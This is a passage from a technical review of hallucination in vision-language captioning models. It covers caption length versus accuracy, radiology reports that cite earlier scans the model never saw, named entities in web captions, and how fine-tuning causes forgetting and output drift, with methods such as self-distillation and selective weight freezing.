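| 6 easy claims and three sentences about the mood | 0.6 | 90% |
| 12 easy claims | 1.2 | 90% |
| 6 easy claims and 6 hard ones | 3.0 | 75% |

Doubling the number of easy claims in a caption doubles the number of false ones but doesn't change precision, the share of claims that are true. Precision falls only when the added claims are harder. Sentences about the mood of an image make the caption longer without changing precision or the number of false claims.

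*Do More Details Always Introduce More Hallucinations in LVLM-based Image Captioning?* (Feng, Tang and colleagues, 2024) discusses why invented objects tend to appear late in captions. One reason is that the later claims are harder. The researchers matched the objects named in captions with their sizes in the images and found that models describe large objects before small ones. Earlier text can also mislead the model. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 counted five people in a scene, but four when the researchers hid the caption's first sentence, which included the word "several".

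However, they argue that CHAIR, the usual measure of invented objects, exaggerates the problem in detailed captions. They manually checked the objects CHAIR flagged in LLaVA-1.5's captions for 500 COCO images and judged over 55% of the flags to be wrong. CHAIR can count a bowl when a caption mentions a toilet bowl, or a car when the caption says there are no cars. It also flagged real objects that the annotators had left out, such as a laptop's keyboard. Long captions contain more of these phrases and small objects, so CHAIR itself causes part of the measured increase in error with length.

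Feng and colleagues also tried to show that a model can add detail without adding errors. Their method has the model write several short facts in parallel, so that an error in one can't cause errors in the others, and then combine them into a caption. With LLaVA-1.5, at one setting of their own CLIP-based scores, recall rose from 26.07 to 26.48 and precision from 28.78 to 28.87. With MiniGPT-4, recall rose by 0.88 points and precision fell by 0.16. These results are weak evidence for the claim, because the changes are tiny and, as the researchers note, CLIP tends to miss details.

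A later paper, *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (Zheng, Qian and colleagues, 2025), argues instead that the risk of late errors comes from running out of things to describe, not from length itself. Invented objects appeared earlier in the captions when the researchers cropped images to about the central third, and also when the prompt already contained two sentences about the image and asked for other details. The cropping result is stronger evidence, because a model asked for further details starts at a point where an ordinary caption would already be well under way.

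Zheng and colleagues then reduced errors without shortening the captions. For each image, they predicted which objects the model was likely to invent, partly by asking it what might lie outside the frame, and lowered the probability of the words for those objects. The share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions with an invented object fell from 52.2% to 41.6%, while average length (100.8 to 100.0 words) and coverage (80.3% to 80.1%) barely changed. The model's original error rate could therefore be reduced at nearly the same caption length and coverage.

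Hu and colleagues divided captions from six models into quarters and compared each sentence with claims taken from a human reference. Contradictions were most common in the middle two quarters, where their rate was on average 10 percentage points higher than in the first. In three of the six models, the last quarter contained fewer contradictions than the first. The share of sentences that neither matched nor contradicted the reference rose from 10% in the first quarter to 28% in the last. Many of these sentences were vague remarks about the atmosphere, but some may have been true details that the reference left out.

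The same researchers used reinforcement learning to reward supported details in the middle of a caption and penalise vague endings. Qwen3-VL-4B's captions for ImageInWords grew from 257 to 412 tokens, while the share of sentences in the last quarter of the captions that contradicted the reference fell from 29.8% to 23.5%. Longer captions therefore need not have a higher error rate, although a much longer caption can still contain more false sentences in total.

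### Separating length from detail

*Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026) reports a method that reduced hallucination but also shortened the average caption from 61.1 to 29.6 words and lowered coverage of objects from 78% to 70%.

Lee (2026), in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, studied models in which they did not. These were public versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B that other groups had trained to prefer better answers over worse ones. Lee made the original model stop earlier by adding a constant to the stop token's score, until its captions matched each trained model's, either in coverage or in number of words. The last two columns give the share of the trained model's reduction in invented objects that stopping early reproduced:

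| Model | Words per caption | Coverage of objects | Share of mentioned objects that were invented | Reproduced at equal coverage | Reproduced at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA-1.5-7B | 89.7 | 80.5% | 14.4% | – | – |
| RLAIF-V | 93.4 | 68.4% | 3.4% | 61% | 0% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 77.6 | 65.1% | 3.9% | 77% | 14% |
| CSR | 75.1 | 66.0% | 5.5% | 86% | 22% |

RLAIF-V's captions were slightly longer than the original model's but had far fewer invented objects. They also named fewer kinds of object, 2.2 per caption instead of 3.2. Word count therefore explains little of the improvement in these models. Most of the improvement comes from naming fewer objects, and the rest from greater accuracy at the same coverage. The split varies by benchmark. On AMBER, stopping early reproduced only 20% of RLAIF-V's improvement but slightly more than all of CSR's. A fourth model improved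 too little for its share to be reliable.

When Lee made the three trained models write longer captions, they recovered only 2% to 9% of the object coverage they had lost. About 95% of the added mentions repeated a kind of object that the caption had already named.

Longer captions can also add little useful detail in models without this kind of training. *CaptionQA* (2025) measured how useful captions were for answering questions about the images. Increasing the average caption length from 21 words to 317 raised the score by 33.8 percentage points, but increasing it further to 471 words added less than half a point. Fine-tuning on very long captions may therefore add little useful detail while training the model to keep writing after it has described everything it can make out.

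## Training captions with information that is not in the image

Some training captions contain facts that are not in the image, because the writer had another source. A radiologist may compare today's scan with last month's, and a news editor knows who attended the event. A better vision encoder can help with small details that the model misses but people can see, but it cannot recover information that is not in the image.

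### Comparisons with earlier scans

Chest X-ray reports are the best-studied case. Radiologists routinely compare a new scan with previous ones and write phrases such as "unchanged from prior exam", but many report-writing models train on single scans, each paired with its report. *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors* (Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar, 2022) found that 76.3% of the reports in MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of about 227,000, contained at least one of 18 keywords such as "unchanged", "prior" and "stable". The true share of reports with comparisons is somewhat lower, because the search also counted phrases like "degenerative changes in the spine".

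*MAIRA-1* (2023) mentions 491 studies whose findings section contains only the sentence "Compared to the prior study there is no significant interval change." A model trained on images paired with this sentence learns to produce text that describes nothing in the image.

Suppose that among scans with a mildly enlarged heart, 50% of the reports add "unchanged", 10% add "larger than before" and 40% make no comparison. A model that cannot tell these cases apart learns to match the frequencies, and if it always picks the most likely option, it writes "unchanged" every time. A perfect image encoder would not solve this, because two patients' scans can look the same today even if one heart was already that size last month and the other has grown. Surgical wires in an image suggest that the patient has had earlier scans, but the image does not show what those scans looked like.

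Models that write radiology reports can compare a scan with earlier ones they never received. Quigley, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation*, found references to earlier studies in 43.0% of the reports from their model, RadTex, which never received an earlier study. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, fine-tuned a newer model, MedGemma-4B, on single scans. MedGemma-4B is an open medical model with 4 billion parameters. One of its reports described the "interval placement" of a catheter and a "decreased size" of the fluid around the right lung, although the model had received only one scan.

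### Whether these phrases are just correct style

In a radiology report, "unchanged" is a claim about two scans, unlike a convention of style such as listing the lungs before the heart. Real reports do use the word, and Kang and colleagues agree that it is appropriate when the radiologist has the earlier scans. A model that writes "unchanged" after seeing only one scan may have learned how radiologists write, but its claim has no basis, even if the heart happens to be the same size. If the patient has never had a scan before, the claim is false.

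False comparisons with earlier exams can also cause harm. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering* that wrongly describing a finding as "stable" can delay treatment, and wrongly describing it as "worsening" can lead to unnecessary procedures. Even a true comparison may be of little use to a reader who doesn't have the earlier report. Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* that a reader can't tell from "cardiac size is unchanged" whether the heart is a normal size.

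Common metrics can hide the problem. If the reference report contains "unchanged", a model that guesses "unchanged" matches it better than one that describes only the current scan. Banerjee and colleagues therefore scored their models against both the original reports and a version from which GPT-4 had removed most of the comparisons with earlier scans.

### Deleting the comparisons

Researchers first tried to solve the problem by removing the comparisons from the training reports, and Li and colleagues still describe this as the dominant strategy in 2026. Quigley and colleagues removed every training sentence containing "prior" or "compar" and retrained RadTex. References to earlier studies fell by 99.8%. The clinical score, which measures whether the generated report mentions the same medical conditions as the real one, fell by 4.0%.

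The 99.8% figure is too high, because the researchers used the same search to clean the training reports and to count the remaining references. In a sample report they published, a model trained on cleaned data still describes part of the chest as "stable in appearance", a phrase the search does not catch.

Deleting whole sentences also removes information about the current scan. In a MIMIC-CXR report that Ramesh and colleagues reproduce, one sentence both compares the scan with an earlier one and reports signs of pneumonia in the right lung. Without that sentence, the training report no longer mentions the pneumonia. Such losses may explain part of the fall in RadTex's clinical score.

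Ramesh and colleagues tried to edit more precisely with two methods, which they developed on 103 hand-edited reports. In the first, a small language model, FilBERT, flagged sentences with comparisons, and GPT-3 rewrote them. The filter reduced the estimated cost of processing the whole collection from $92,000 to $16,560. In the second, another model, GILBERT, labelled each word "keep" or "remove", and software deleted the words labelled "remove". GILBERT's deletions matched those of human editors with an F1 of 0.84, compared with 0.56 for the rewriting method.

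Running GILBERT on the whole collection cut the number of keywords by 68%, from 259,376 to 82,074. Some of the remaining keywords were harmless, such as "changes" in the spine. But GILBERT could not repair the grammar, so "The cardiomediastinal and hilar contours are unchanged" became "The cardiomediastinal and hilar contours."

Some sentences cannot be fixed without looking at the image. Ramesh and colleagues told the medical editors of their test set to replace "heart size is stable" with a description of the heart's current state. Neither automatic method could do this reliably, because neither had access to the image and "stable" does not indicate whether the heart is enlarged.

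Partial cleaning may achieve very little. Banerjee and colleagues had GPT-4 edit about 20,000 reports, then used them to fine-tune a model that contains a 7-billion-parameter language model. The share of the model's reports that referred to earlier exams rose from 51.6% to 56.0% after this training. The researchers conclude that better training data alone cannot solve the problem.

Their data do not justify that conclusion. They had deliberately chosen reports with many comparisons to earlier exams, and GPT-4 removed only about 60% of these references. By their count, 23,169 lines in the 19,806 edited reports still referred to earlier exams, or about 1.2 lines per report. The model produced 1.3 such lines per report both before and after the training. Because the training reports still contained so many comparisons, there was little reason to expect the model to stop making them.

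The same researchers had more success when they trained the model to prefer the edited version of each report over the original. Between 21% and 27% of its reports then referred to earlier exams, depending on the settings. The setting with the largest reduction may have made the reports less accurate in other ways. In a sample of 33 studies, radiologists found major errors in 85% of the reports from that setting, compared with 64% before.

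### Supplying the earlier scans

More recent systems give the model the information that the radiologist had. *MAIRA-2* (Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues, 2024) can take the previous scan and its report, along with the current images and the reason for the examination. Only 26.5% of its training examples included a previous study. A model trained on examples with and without a previous study can learn to limit comparisons to cases where it has one.

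Kang and colleagues tested whether models learn this. They assembled a large set of structured reports with up to four kinds of context: several views of the chest, the reason for the scan, the technique, and previous studies. They fine-tuned one version of MedGemma-4B with this context and another on single images alone. Then they tested both without any context and searched the reports for 33 words and phrases that suggest a comparison:

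| Part of the report | Trained without context | Trained with context |
|---|---|---|
| Findings (detailed observations) | 22.9% | 10.7% |
| Impression (short conclusion) | 43.8% | 25.8% |

Neither version had an earlier scan during this test, so the improvement must come from training, where the model partly learned not to make comparisons without an earlier scan. The experiment does not isolate the effect of the earlier scans, because the training also added other context and the word list includes terms such as "new" and "increased" that do not always refer to an earlier scan.

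A quarter of the impressions still contained wording that compared the scan with an earlier one. One likely reason is that a patient's first scan in the dataset may not be the first they ever had. The radiologist could have compared it with an earlier scan that is missing from the dataset, so even some training examples without an earlier study would say "unchanged".

The context has to be present both in training and in use to help. On the test set for impressions, MedGemma-4B scored 52.7 for clinical accuracy with no context at either stage, 52.6 with context only in use, 51.6 with context only in training, and 57.1 with context at both stages. A model must also handle the longer input. When Kang and colleagues gave the full context to CheXagent-3B, it often replaced the whole impression with a word or two, such as "Pneumonia", and its score fell from 54.3 to 46.0.

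A model that has the earlier scan can still compare it incorrectly with the current one, so an evaluator has to check whether each comparison is true. Counting comparison words is enough only when the model has no earlier scan, because every comparison is then unfounded. *A Review of Longitudinal Radiology Report Generation* (2025) considers earlier scans essential for reliable reports, but *Standardizing Longitudinal Radiology Report Evaluation via Large Language Model Annotation* (2026) finds that suitable tools for checking descriptions of change are still scarce.

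### Choosing between the two

Deleting comparisons with earlier scans makes sense if the model will only ever receive one image. The comparisons would be useless in that case, and removing them takes much less work than collecting patients' histories. The cleaning should remove every comparison but keep any finding about the current scan that appears in the same sentence.

When readers need to know what has changed since an earlier scan, deleting comparisons from the training reports removes the information the reports are meant to provide. Li and colleagues object that a model trained without comparisons loses the ability to describe change even when it is given an earlier scan. A model for these readers needs earlier scans in both training and use. It should also train on examples without earlier scans, with any comparisons deleted from their reports, so this approach combines supplying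 earlier scans with deleting comparisons.

Li and colleagues propose a third option that needs no retraining. They take the difference between a model's internal activations for reports with and without comparisons to earlier scans, and use it to steer the model away from such comparisons as it writes. A user can turn the steering off when an earlier scan is available. With BiomedGPT, a classifier's average estimate of the probability that a report contained these comparisons fell from 0.24 to 0.19, a fairly modest drop, while a score for clinical accuracy rose from 0.22 to 0.32. The researchers found LLaVA-Med, which has the same basic design as LLaVA, harder to steer.

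### Names and places in web captions

News and web captions can contain information that is not in the image. According to *Hypernymization of named entity-rich captions for grounding-based multi-modal pretraining* (2023), 97% of the captions in NYTimes800k, a large set of news photographs, include at least one named entity, such as a person or a place. If a photograph of a concert crowd gives no clue to the city, a model trained on it with the caption "Crowd at a concert in Los Angeles" can learn only that Los Angeles is a likely place for a concert.

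An early solution was to replace names in captions with general terms. In *Conceptual Captions*, Sharma, Ding and colleagues (2018) built a dataset of about 3.3 million image-caption pairs, taking the captions from the text that websites attach to images. According to Google's *Creating Conceptual Captions*, software shortened one caption to "Crowd at a concert" and changed "Former Miss World Priyanka Chopra on the red carpet" to "actor on the red carpet". This step removed about 20% of the captions that reached it, often because too little text remained.

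Google says it made the replacement because many names cannot be worked out from the pixels and, even when they can, it is hard for a model to learn to identify individuals and write descriptions at the same time. It suggests leaving names to a separate system that could use other data, such as the photograph's GPS location.

The general terms are not always visible either. A picture of a woman on a red carpet does not prove that she is an actor. *Large-scale representation learning from visually grounded untranscribed speech* (2019) gives the example of a caption about Justin Timberlake at a festival in Franklin, Tennessee, that became "pop artist performs at the festival in a city". A viewer might see a singer on a stage, but probably could not tell the genre or that the festival was in a city. Replacing names with general terms makes the model's guesses less specific, and so more often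 right, but the model still has to guess some details that the image does not show.

Replacing names also removes information that many readers want. *Informative Image Captioning with External Sources of Information* (2019) calls this a "severe loss of information". It restored the original names to the captions and gave the captioning model a list of labels from specialised recognition systems along with each image. *Meta CLIP 1.2* (2024) instead takes the text that accompanies a web image and edits it to fit the picture, so the captioner can get a name from that text without having to guess it.

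The choice again depends on what information the model will have in use. A captioner for a newspaper archive can receive the photographer's notes, so it makes sense to keep names in the training captions and include the notes as input. An app that describes a blind person's photographs often has only the image, so its training captions should say "a singer on a stage" rather than name the singer.

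## Loss of general knowledge and its link to hallucination

Fine-tuning on captions can make a model much worse at tasks it handled before. *Model-Dowser* (Hwang, Nguyen and Kim, 2026) reports that training NVILA-Lite-2B, an open model with 2 billion parameters, on 10,000 examples from COCO cut its accuracy on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs, from 70.8% to 8.1%. Such a model might invent details because it can no longer recognize what is in the image. The cause would then be the lost knowledge rather than the training captions, and a developer could prevent the problem by protecting the weights that hold the old skills.

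### What a lower score can mean

A model may score lower after fine-tuning because the training erased knowledge from its weights, or because it no longer expresses knowledge it still has when asked in the usual way. One possible cause of the second problem is output drift, a change in which words the model tends to produce. For example, a base model might answer "blue" when a user asks for the colour of a door. After fine-tuning on dense captions, it might answer with a paragraph about a bicycle, a brick wall and a blue door. A test that accepts only one-word answers would mark this as wrong, even though the model still recognises the colour.

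Something like this probably happened when Hwang and colleagues trained the same model on IconQA, a set of questions about icon images. Its score fell to zero on TextVQA and on GQA, which asks about everyday photographs, but barely changed on MMBench, a broad multiple-choice test, going from 78.1% to 78.0%. The model had probably learned to give every answer in IconQA's format, because a model that could no longer interpret images would have failed all three tests.

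Researchers can look for unexpressed knowledge by changing the prompt or by training the model further on something unrelated. If an old skill returns after training that does not teach it, the earlier fine-tuning had not erased it.

A fine-tuned model may invent details because it has lost the ability to recognise something and guesses instead. If so, preventing forgetting should make its captions more accurate. Forgetting and hallucination may also share a cause, since a drift in word choice could both spoil the model's answers to questions it used to answer correctly and put words from the training data into captions where they do not belong. A third possibility is that the model has learned to state details it could never make out, in which case it would go on inventing them even if it forgot nothing. Each explanation could apply to different errors, even within one caption.

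### Early experiments with image classification

Zhai, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Catastrophic Forgetting in Multimodal Large Language Models*, trained LLaVA on one of four image-classification datasets at a time and tested it on the other three. (This is not the team that wrote *HallE-Control*.) One dataset contains handwritten digits, and the others contain photographs. They kept the vision encoder frozen.

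When training changed only the projector, one pass over any of the photograph datasets also improved accuracy on the other two. The researchers think the first pass aligned the image vectors better with the words. In the second and third passes, the model began to overfit and hallucinate. When training also changed the language model, through LoRA, accuracy on the other datasets dropped significantly after one pass.

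The wrong answers often came from the training data. The researchers showed an airplane to a model trained on digits and asked it to choose from ten classes, including "airplane". It answered, "The airplane is 8." Models trained on two of the photograph datasets called an airplane a butterfly or an aircraft carrier.

The answer "The airplane is 8" names the airplane, so training had not erased the model's ability to recognise one. Output drift added a digit that the image does not support. The butterfly case is harder to interpret, because the model may have lost the distinction or may only be more likely to output the class names it has just learned.

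The paper also uses "hallucination" more broadly than captioning research does. It counts "a picture of a fish in a tank" as a hallucination for an image labelled "aquarium fish", although that would be an accurate caption.

### Counting and the drift in word choice

Zhu and colleagues measured output drift directly. They trained LLaVA-OneVision, which has a 7-billion-parameter language model, on five tasks in turn: identifying birds, counting objects, answering medical questions, reading text in photographs and telling the time from clocks. None of the five is captioning. They then tested the model on eight other benchmarks, including questions about charts, documents and science. The results are averages over three different orders of the tasks, in percentage points:

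| Part of the model that training changed | Gain on each new task | Change on the eight other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | +29.9 | −27.4 |
| Vision encoder | +9.6 | −10.8 |
| Whole language model | +31.8 | −23.3 |
| All MLP layers | +31.1 | −15.7 |
| MLP gate and up layers | +30.5 | −2.1 |
| Attention projections | +24.9 | −0.6 |

The loss of 23.3 points accumulated over five rounds of training. When the researchers trained the language model on a single task, the loss averaged 2.8 points, ranging from zero for birds to 7.7 points for counting. This result alone is therefore not a reason to expect a 23-point loss from fine-tuning a captioner once.

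The choice of layers matters because of what each one does. The model predicts the next word from a running sum of vectors, to which every attention layer and every MLP (the feed-forward network) adds something. The MLP computes:

MLP(x) = W_down(φ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

Here φ is a non-linear function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element. The gate and up matrices detect patterns in x, and the down matrix adds the matching content to the running sum. Training only the gate and up matrices can change when the model uses a piece of content, but not the content itself. The attention projections mainly control which positions exchange information.

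Training only the attention projections protects some models more than others. LLaVA-NeXT still lost 7.7 points with attention-only training, compared with 35.9 points from training its whole language model. Qwen2.5-VL gained 0.6 points with attention-only training.

Zhu and colleagues suspected that much of the loss was output drift, because the answers in the counting task always contain a number. To check, they had the model write ordinary captions for 100 images during its training on counting. At each position in a caption, they recorded the highest probability that the model gave to any of 38 number tokens, such as "2" or "three":

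B = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/Tᵢ) Σₜ max p(v | earlier words, image i), with v ranging over the number tokens

N is the number of images and Tᵢ is the length of caption i. Higher values of B went with lower scores on the other benchmarks, with a rank correlation of −0.84 across training steps and methods. This correlation is weaker evidence of a causal link than it looks, because both quantities change during training and would correlate even without one.

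The results of later training are stronger evidence that training on counting had erased little of what seemed lost. In the fully fine-tuned model, the average on the other benchmarks fell from 76% to 63% after training on counting. It then rose to 74% after training on medical questions, which do not teach a model to read charts or documents. In the language-model and MLP versions, the number tokens also became less likely again after the medical training. The remaining two-point loss could be erased knowledge or a new drift toward medical answers.

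The captions changed in the same way. For a photograph of knitted boots, the base model mentioned their orange soles. After training on counting, it answered "There are 2 boots in this image." After further training on medical questions, it again described grey and orange knitted boots. The counting caption leaves out almost everything but is not false, so in this case output drift lowered coverage without affecting precision.

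The example of a bed photograph is less clear. The base model described "white pillows", but after training on birds it described one blue pillow, and after training on counting it wrote "There is 1 pillows in this image." At least one of these captions is probably wrong or incomplete, but the study did not check individual details against the image.

Drift can also occur without showing in a model's ordinary answers. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined text-only models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers ran 10,000 samples of unrelated text through each model before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the change in its internal vectors at each of the first five tokens. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the average change corresponded to words such as "culinary". When the researchers added a scaled-up version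 of this change to the model's vectors, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with text about baking cakes.

Removing the difference made the models worse on their own training data and better on unrelated text. The researchers attribute the difference to overfitting on examples that all share a concept, and mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed it. Narrow captioning examples also have much in common, since they all describe images in the same way, so captioners may well carry similar traces. But the researchers had to amplify the difference to get text about cakes, so its presence alone doesn't mean a model will write about its training domain unprompted.

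### New facts and old ones

Learning new facts can also damage a model's existing knowledge. In 2024, Zorik Gekhman and colleagues showed that text-only models fine-tuned on unfamiliar facts began to give wrong answers to questions they had answered correctly before. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues rebuilt that experiment to find the cause.

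In the experiment, a hallucination is a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning, so forgetting a fact and then answering wrongly counts as one. An unsupported detail in a caption is different, because the base model may never have been able to make out the right detail. The experiment can therefore show how forgetting works, but not how many invented details forgetting causes.

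The researchers asked the model Qwen2.5-1.5B each question 20 times, with different examples in the prompt each time. They counted a fact as known if the model always answered correctly and as unknown if it never did. They trained the model on 8,000 facts of each kind and tested it on other known facts. Accuracy on these peaked at 93% while the model was learning the answer format, then fell by 15 percentage points as it learned the unknown facts.

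| Training | Unknown facts learned | Accuracy on other known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with known and unknown facts | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Ordinary, with known facts only | – | 95.8% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| LoRA (rank 64) | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

Training on known facts alone caused no such fall, so the new facts were responsible, not fine-tuning in general. The one exception was that training on well-known facts reduced accuracy on weakly known facts from about 16% to 5%.

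Attention-only training protected the old facts by preventing the model from learning new ones. It may also work less well in larger models. In an appendix on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, training all the attention projections did not give enough protection, so the researchers restricted training to a single type of projection.

Self-distillation protected most of the old facts and still let the model learn the new ones. The researchers first trained the model for one pass on known facts, so that it learned the answer format. They saved a frozen copy, called the teacher, and went on training the model itself, called the student, with two terms in the loss:

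L = L_task + λ L_distill

L_distill = τ² × average over positions of KL(softmax(z_teacher / τ) ‖ softmax(z_student / τ))

L_task is the standard cross-entropy loss. Each z is a model's list of token scores, which softmax turns into probabilities. The temperature τ controls how sharply the probabilities concentrate on the top choices. λ sets the weight of the second term. KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q) is zero when the two distributions are equal and grows as the student's distribution differs more from the teacher's.

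Suppose the student has to learn that a made-up town, Bergadena, is in Greece. The teacher gives Italy a probability of 0.5, Spain 0.3 and Greece 0.2. Ordinary training pushes Greece toward 1 and the others toward 0. If λ and τ are both 1, the combined loss is lowest halfway between the training answer and the teacher's probabilities, at 0.6 for Greece, 0.25 for Italy and 0.15 for Spain. Greece is now the most likely word, so the student gives the new answer, but Italy and Spain keep some probability.

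With self-distillation, accuracy on the old facts ended only about 2 points below its peak. Penalising changes to the weights worked much less well, because it limits how far the weights move regardless of which answers the movement favours. The benefit of self-distillation extended beyond trivia questions. When Kaplan and colleagues trained the model on 15,000 ordinary instructions, accuracy on known facts fell 7.4 points from its peak with ordinary training, 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training.

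One explanation for the lost facts is that the model imitates its training examples. Every example contains an answer, so the model may learn to answer confidently whether or not it knows. If imitation were the only cause, training on any set of facts the model doesn't know should do about the same damage.

To test this, the researchers taught the model which countries various invented places are in. Some places had names built from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. With a million new facts, accuracy on known facts fell by 39 points for the name-like places and by no more than 4 for the random identifiers. The model imitated the same number of answers and learned the same number of facts in both cases, so neither imitation alone nor a lack of storage space can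 explain the difference.

With smaller sets of 10,000 facts, the loss was 10.3 points for name-like places, 7.2 for names with one random piece, 3.8 for names with two random pieces and 2.1 for fully random identifiers. Before training, the places' resemblance to real cities in the model's internal vectors decreased in the same order.

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern by treating the model as a memory that links a vector k for each subject to a vector u for its answer. One training step on a new fact changes the score of answer y for an old subject by:

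η × ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ × ⟨k_new, k_old⟩

Here η is the learning rate, u_a is the vector of the new answer, ū is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction, and the angle brackets measure how closely two vectors align. If Bergadena and Milan have similar vectors, training the model to place Bergadena in Greece also shifts its answer for Milan toward Greece. A random identifier has a vector unlike Milan's, so training on it does little harm.

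Imitation may still cause some hallucination, because the experiment tested only questions that the model had once answered correctly. A model may learn from its training answers to guess at things it never knew, as Kang and colleagues found with unfamiliar exam questions. The experiment is probably more relevant to captioners trained on captions that name a hotel or a city, because these captions teach facts that could interfere with others. A caption like "a blue door" teaches hardly any lasting fact about the world.

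### How much captioning makes a model forget

How much a model forgets after captioning fine-tuning varies widely. The same training on COCO lowered NVILA-Lite-2B's TextVQA score to 8.1%, but lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's only from 58.3% to 52.7%. In *Curvature-Guided Mixing for MLLM Adaptation*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) trained two models on Flickr30k, another set of photographs with short captions. LLaVA-1.5-7B's average over eight general benchmarks fell from 66.1 to 53.6, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B's fell from 75.7 to 68.1.

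Training settings matter as well as the model. LLaVA-1.5-7B lost 20 points on TextVQA in Yang and colleagues' experiment, but 8 points when Hwang and colleagues trained it on captions from the same dataset. Yang's team used a learning rate five times as high, although the teams also used different numbers of layers and examples.

Li, Zhang and colleagues, in *Fine-Tuning VLMs Without Forgetting Is Easier Than You Think*, a paper from the ICLR 2026 conference, argue that ordinary precautions avoid most forgetting. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to pick the right name for the object in a photograph from four options, then tested it on unfamiliar questions about unfamiliar kinds of images:

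| How they trained the language model | Accuracy on the new task | Change on unfamiliar questions and images |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, learning rate 0.00001 | 91.6% | −33.6 points |
| All weights, learning rate 0.000001 | 91.4% | −1.5 points |
| LoRA, learning rate 0.0001 | 91.1% | −3.0 points |

Cutting the learning rate to a tenth removed nearly all the forgetting and lowered the score on the new task by 0.2 points. LLaVA-1.5-7B did slightly worse with similar precautions, losing 3.7 points.

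One problem remained at the low learning rate. Fine-tuning lowered accuracy from about 53% to 43% on new questions about the kind of photographs used in training, such as where an animal lives. The researchers then replaced one wrong option in each question with the name of the object in the photograph. This lowered the base model's accuracy from 53% to 42%, and the fine-tuned model's from 43% to 5.6%. The fine-tuned model was choosing the object's name regardless of the question, which points to output drift rather than lost knowledge about animals.

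Replacing half of the training examples with varied general instructions greatly reduced this problem and lowered performance on the new task by only about one point. Adding another naming task, with flowers, barely helped because it gave the model new kinds of images but no practice at different kinds of question. All of these tests were multiple-choice, so they show that developers can preserve a model's ability to answer questions, but they do not measure the accuracy of its captions.

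Two methods from 2026 protect old skills by choosing which weights to change. *Model-Dowser* scores each weight before fine-tuning:

S = ‖J‖ × |W| × |h|

|W| is the size of the weight, |h| is the strength of the signal that reaches it, and ‖J‖ is how strongly the model's output responds to a change at that point. Hwang and colleagues then freeze the highest-scoring 90% of the weights and train the rest. They calculate the scores from text that the model itself generates, so they do not need its original training data. After training on COCO captions, NVILA-Lite-2B scored 69.3% on TextVQA, close to its original 70.8%. Protecting the old skills did not hold back the new one either. LLaVA-1.5-7B reached a CIDEr score of 123.6 on COCO captions with this method and 100.0 with full fine-tuning of the same layers.

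Yang and colleagues instead train the model normally and then move each weight part of the way back toward its old value:

w = w_tuned + λ(w_base − w_tuned), where λ = αh_base / (h_tuned + αh_base)

Here h_base estimates how sharply the loss on the old tasks rises when that weight changes, h_tuned estimates the same for the loss on the captions, and α sets the importance of the old tasks. With α = 0.1, the weight moves 9% of the way back if the two estimates are equal, and 91% if h_base is 100 times as large as h_tuned.

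One version of this method raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's average on the eight benchmarks from 53.6 to 63.8 and Qwen2.5-VL-3B's from 68.1 to 74.5, but it also removed some of the captioning style. The paper's combined scores imply that LLaVA's score on Flickr30k captions dropped from 53.6 to about 48. Neither paper measured unsupported details in the captions.

### Whether forgetting explains the invented details

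A captioner for 3D printing gives the clearest case of a false detail that forgetting cannot explain. In *Hybrid Reasoning for Perception, Explanation, and Autonomous Action in Manufacturing*, Margadji and Pattinson (2025) fine-tuned a model based on Llama 3.2 on close-up images of a printer's nozzle. The captions came from templates that state the printer's recorded flow rate, where 100% is normal.

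In one image, the true flow rate was 300%. The base model's zero-shot caption described a blurry metal object, probably a funnel, with a yellow light shining on it, but lacked the detail the task needs. The fine-tuned model incorrectly stated a flow rate of 100% and added that good extrusion produces clean edges.

The flow rates given by the fine-tuned model were off by an average of 82.9 percentage points. The rates in the dataset seem to be spread roughly evenly between 30% and 300%. If so, a model that wrote "100%" under every image would be off by about 83 points. The fine-tuned model had learned to include a flow rate in its captions but not to determine it from the image, and there is no evidence that the base model could do so either.

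The researchers then added a second image network, which encodes the picture as a single extra token for the language model. The average error fell to 17.6 points. More training without this network had not helped, so the main obstacle was the missing visual information, as expected from the mismatch argument.

Full fine-tuning destroyed nearly all of the model's ability to caption ordinary photographs and answer questions about text, with or without the extra network, but the model could still state fairly accurate flow rates. LoRA preserved 93% to 96% of the original captioning and question-answering scores, though the test used only 100 examples of each task. Without the extra network, however, the LoRA versions did not learn flow rates reliably, so they could state false ones despite keeping their general skills.

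Output drift probably does explain another kind of error in the same system. After full fine-tuning, ordinary photographs from Flickr30k received captions much like those in the printing dataset. If such a caption gives a flow rate for a street scene, the same drift has both damaged the model's general captioning ability and produced an unsupported detail. This kind of error is mainly a risk for captioners that receive images from outside their training domain. A developer who expects such images has good reason to use LoRA or to mix general data into the fine-tuning set.

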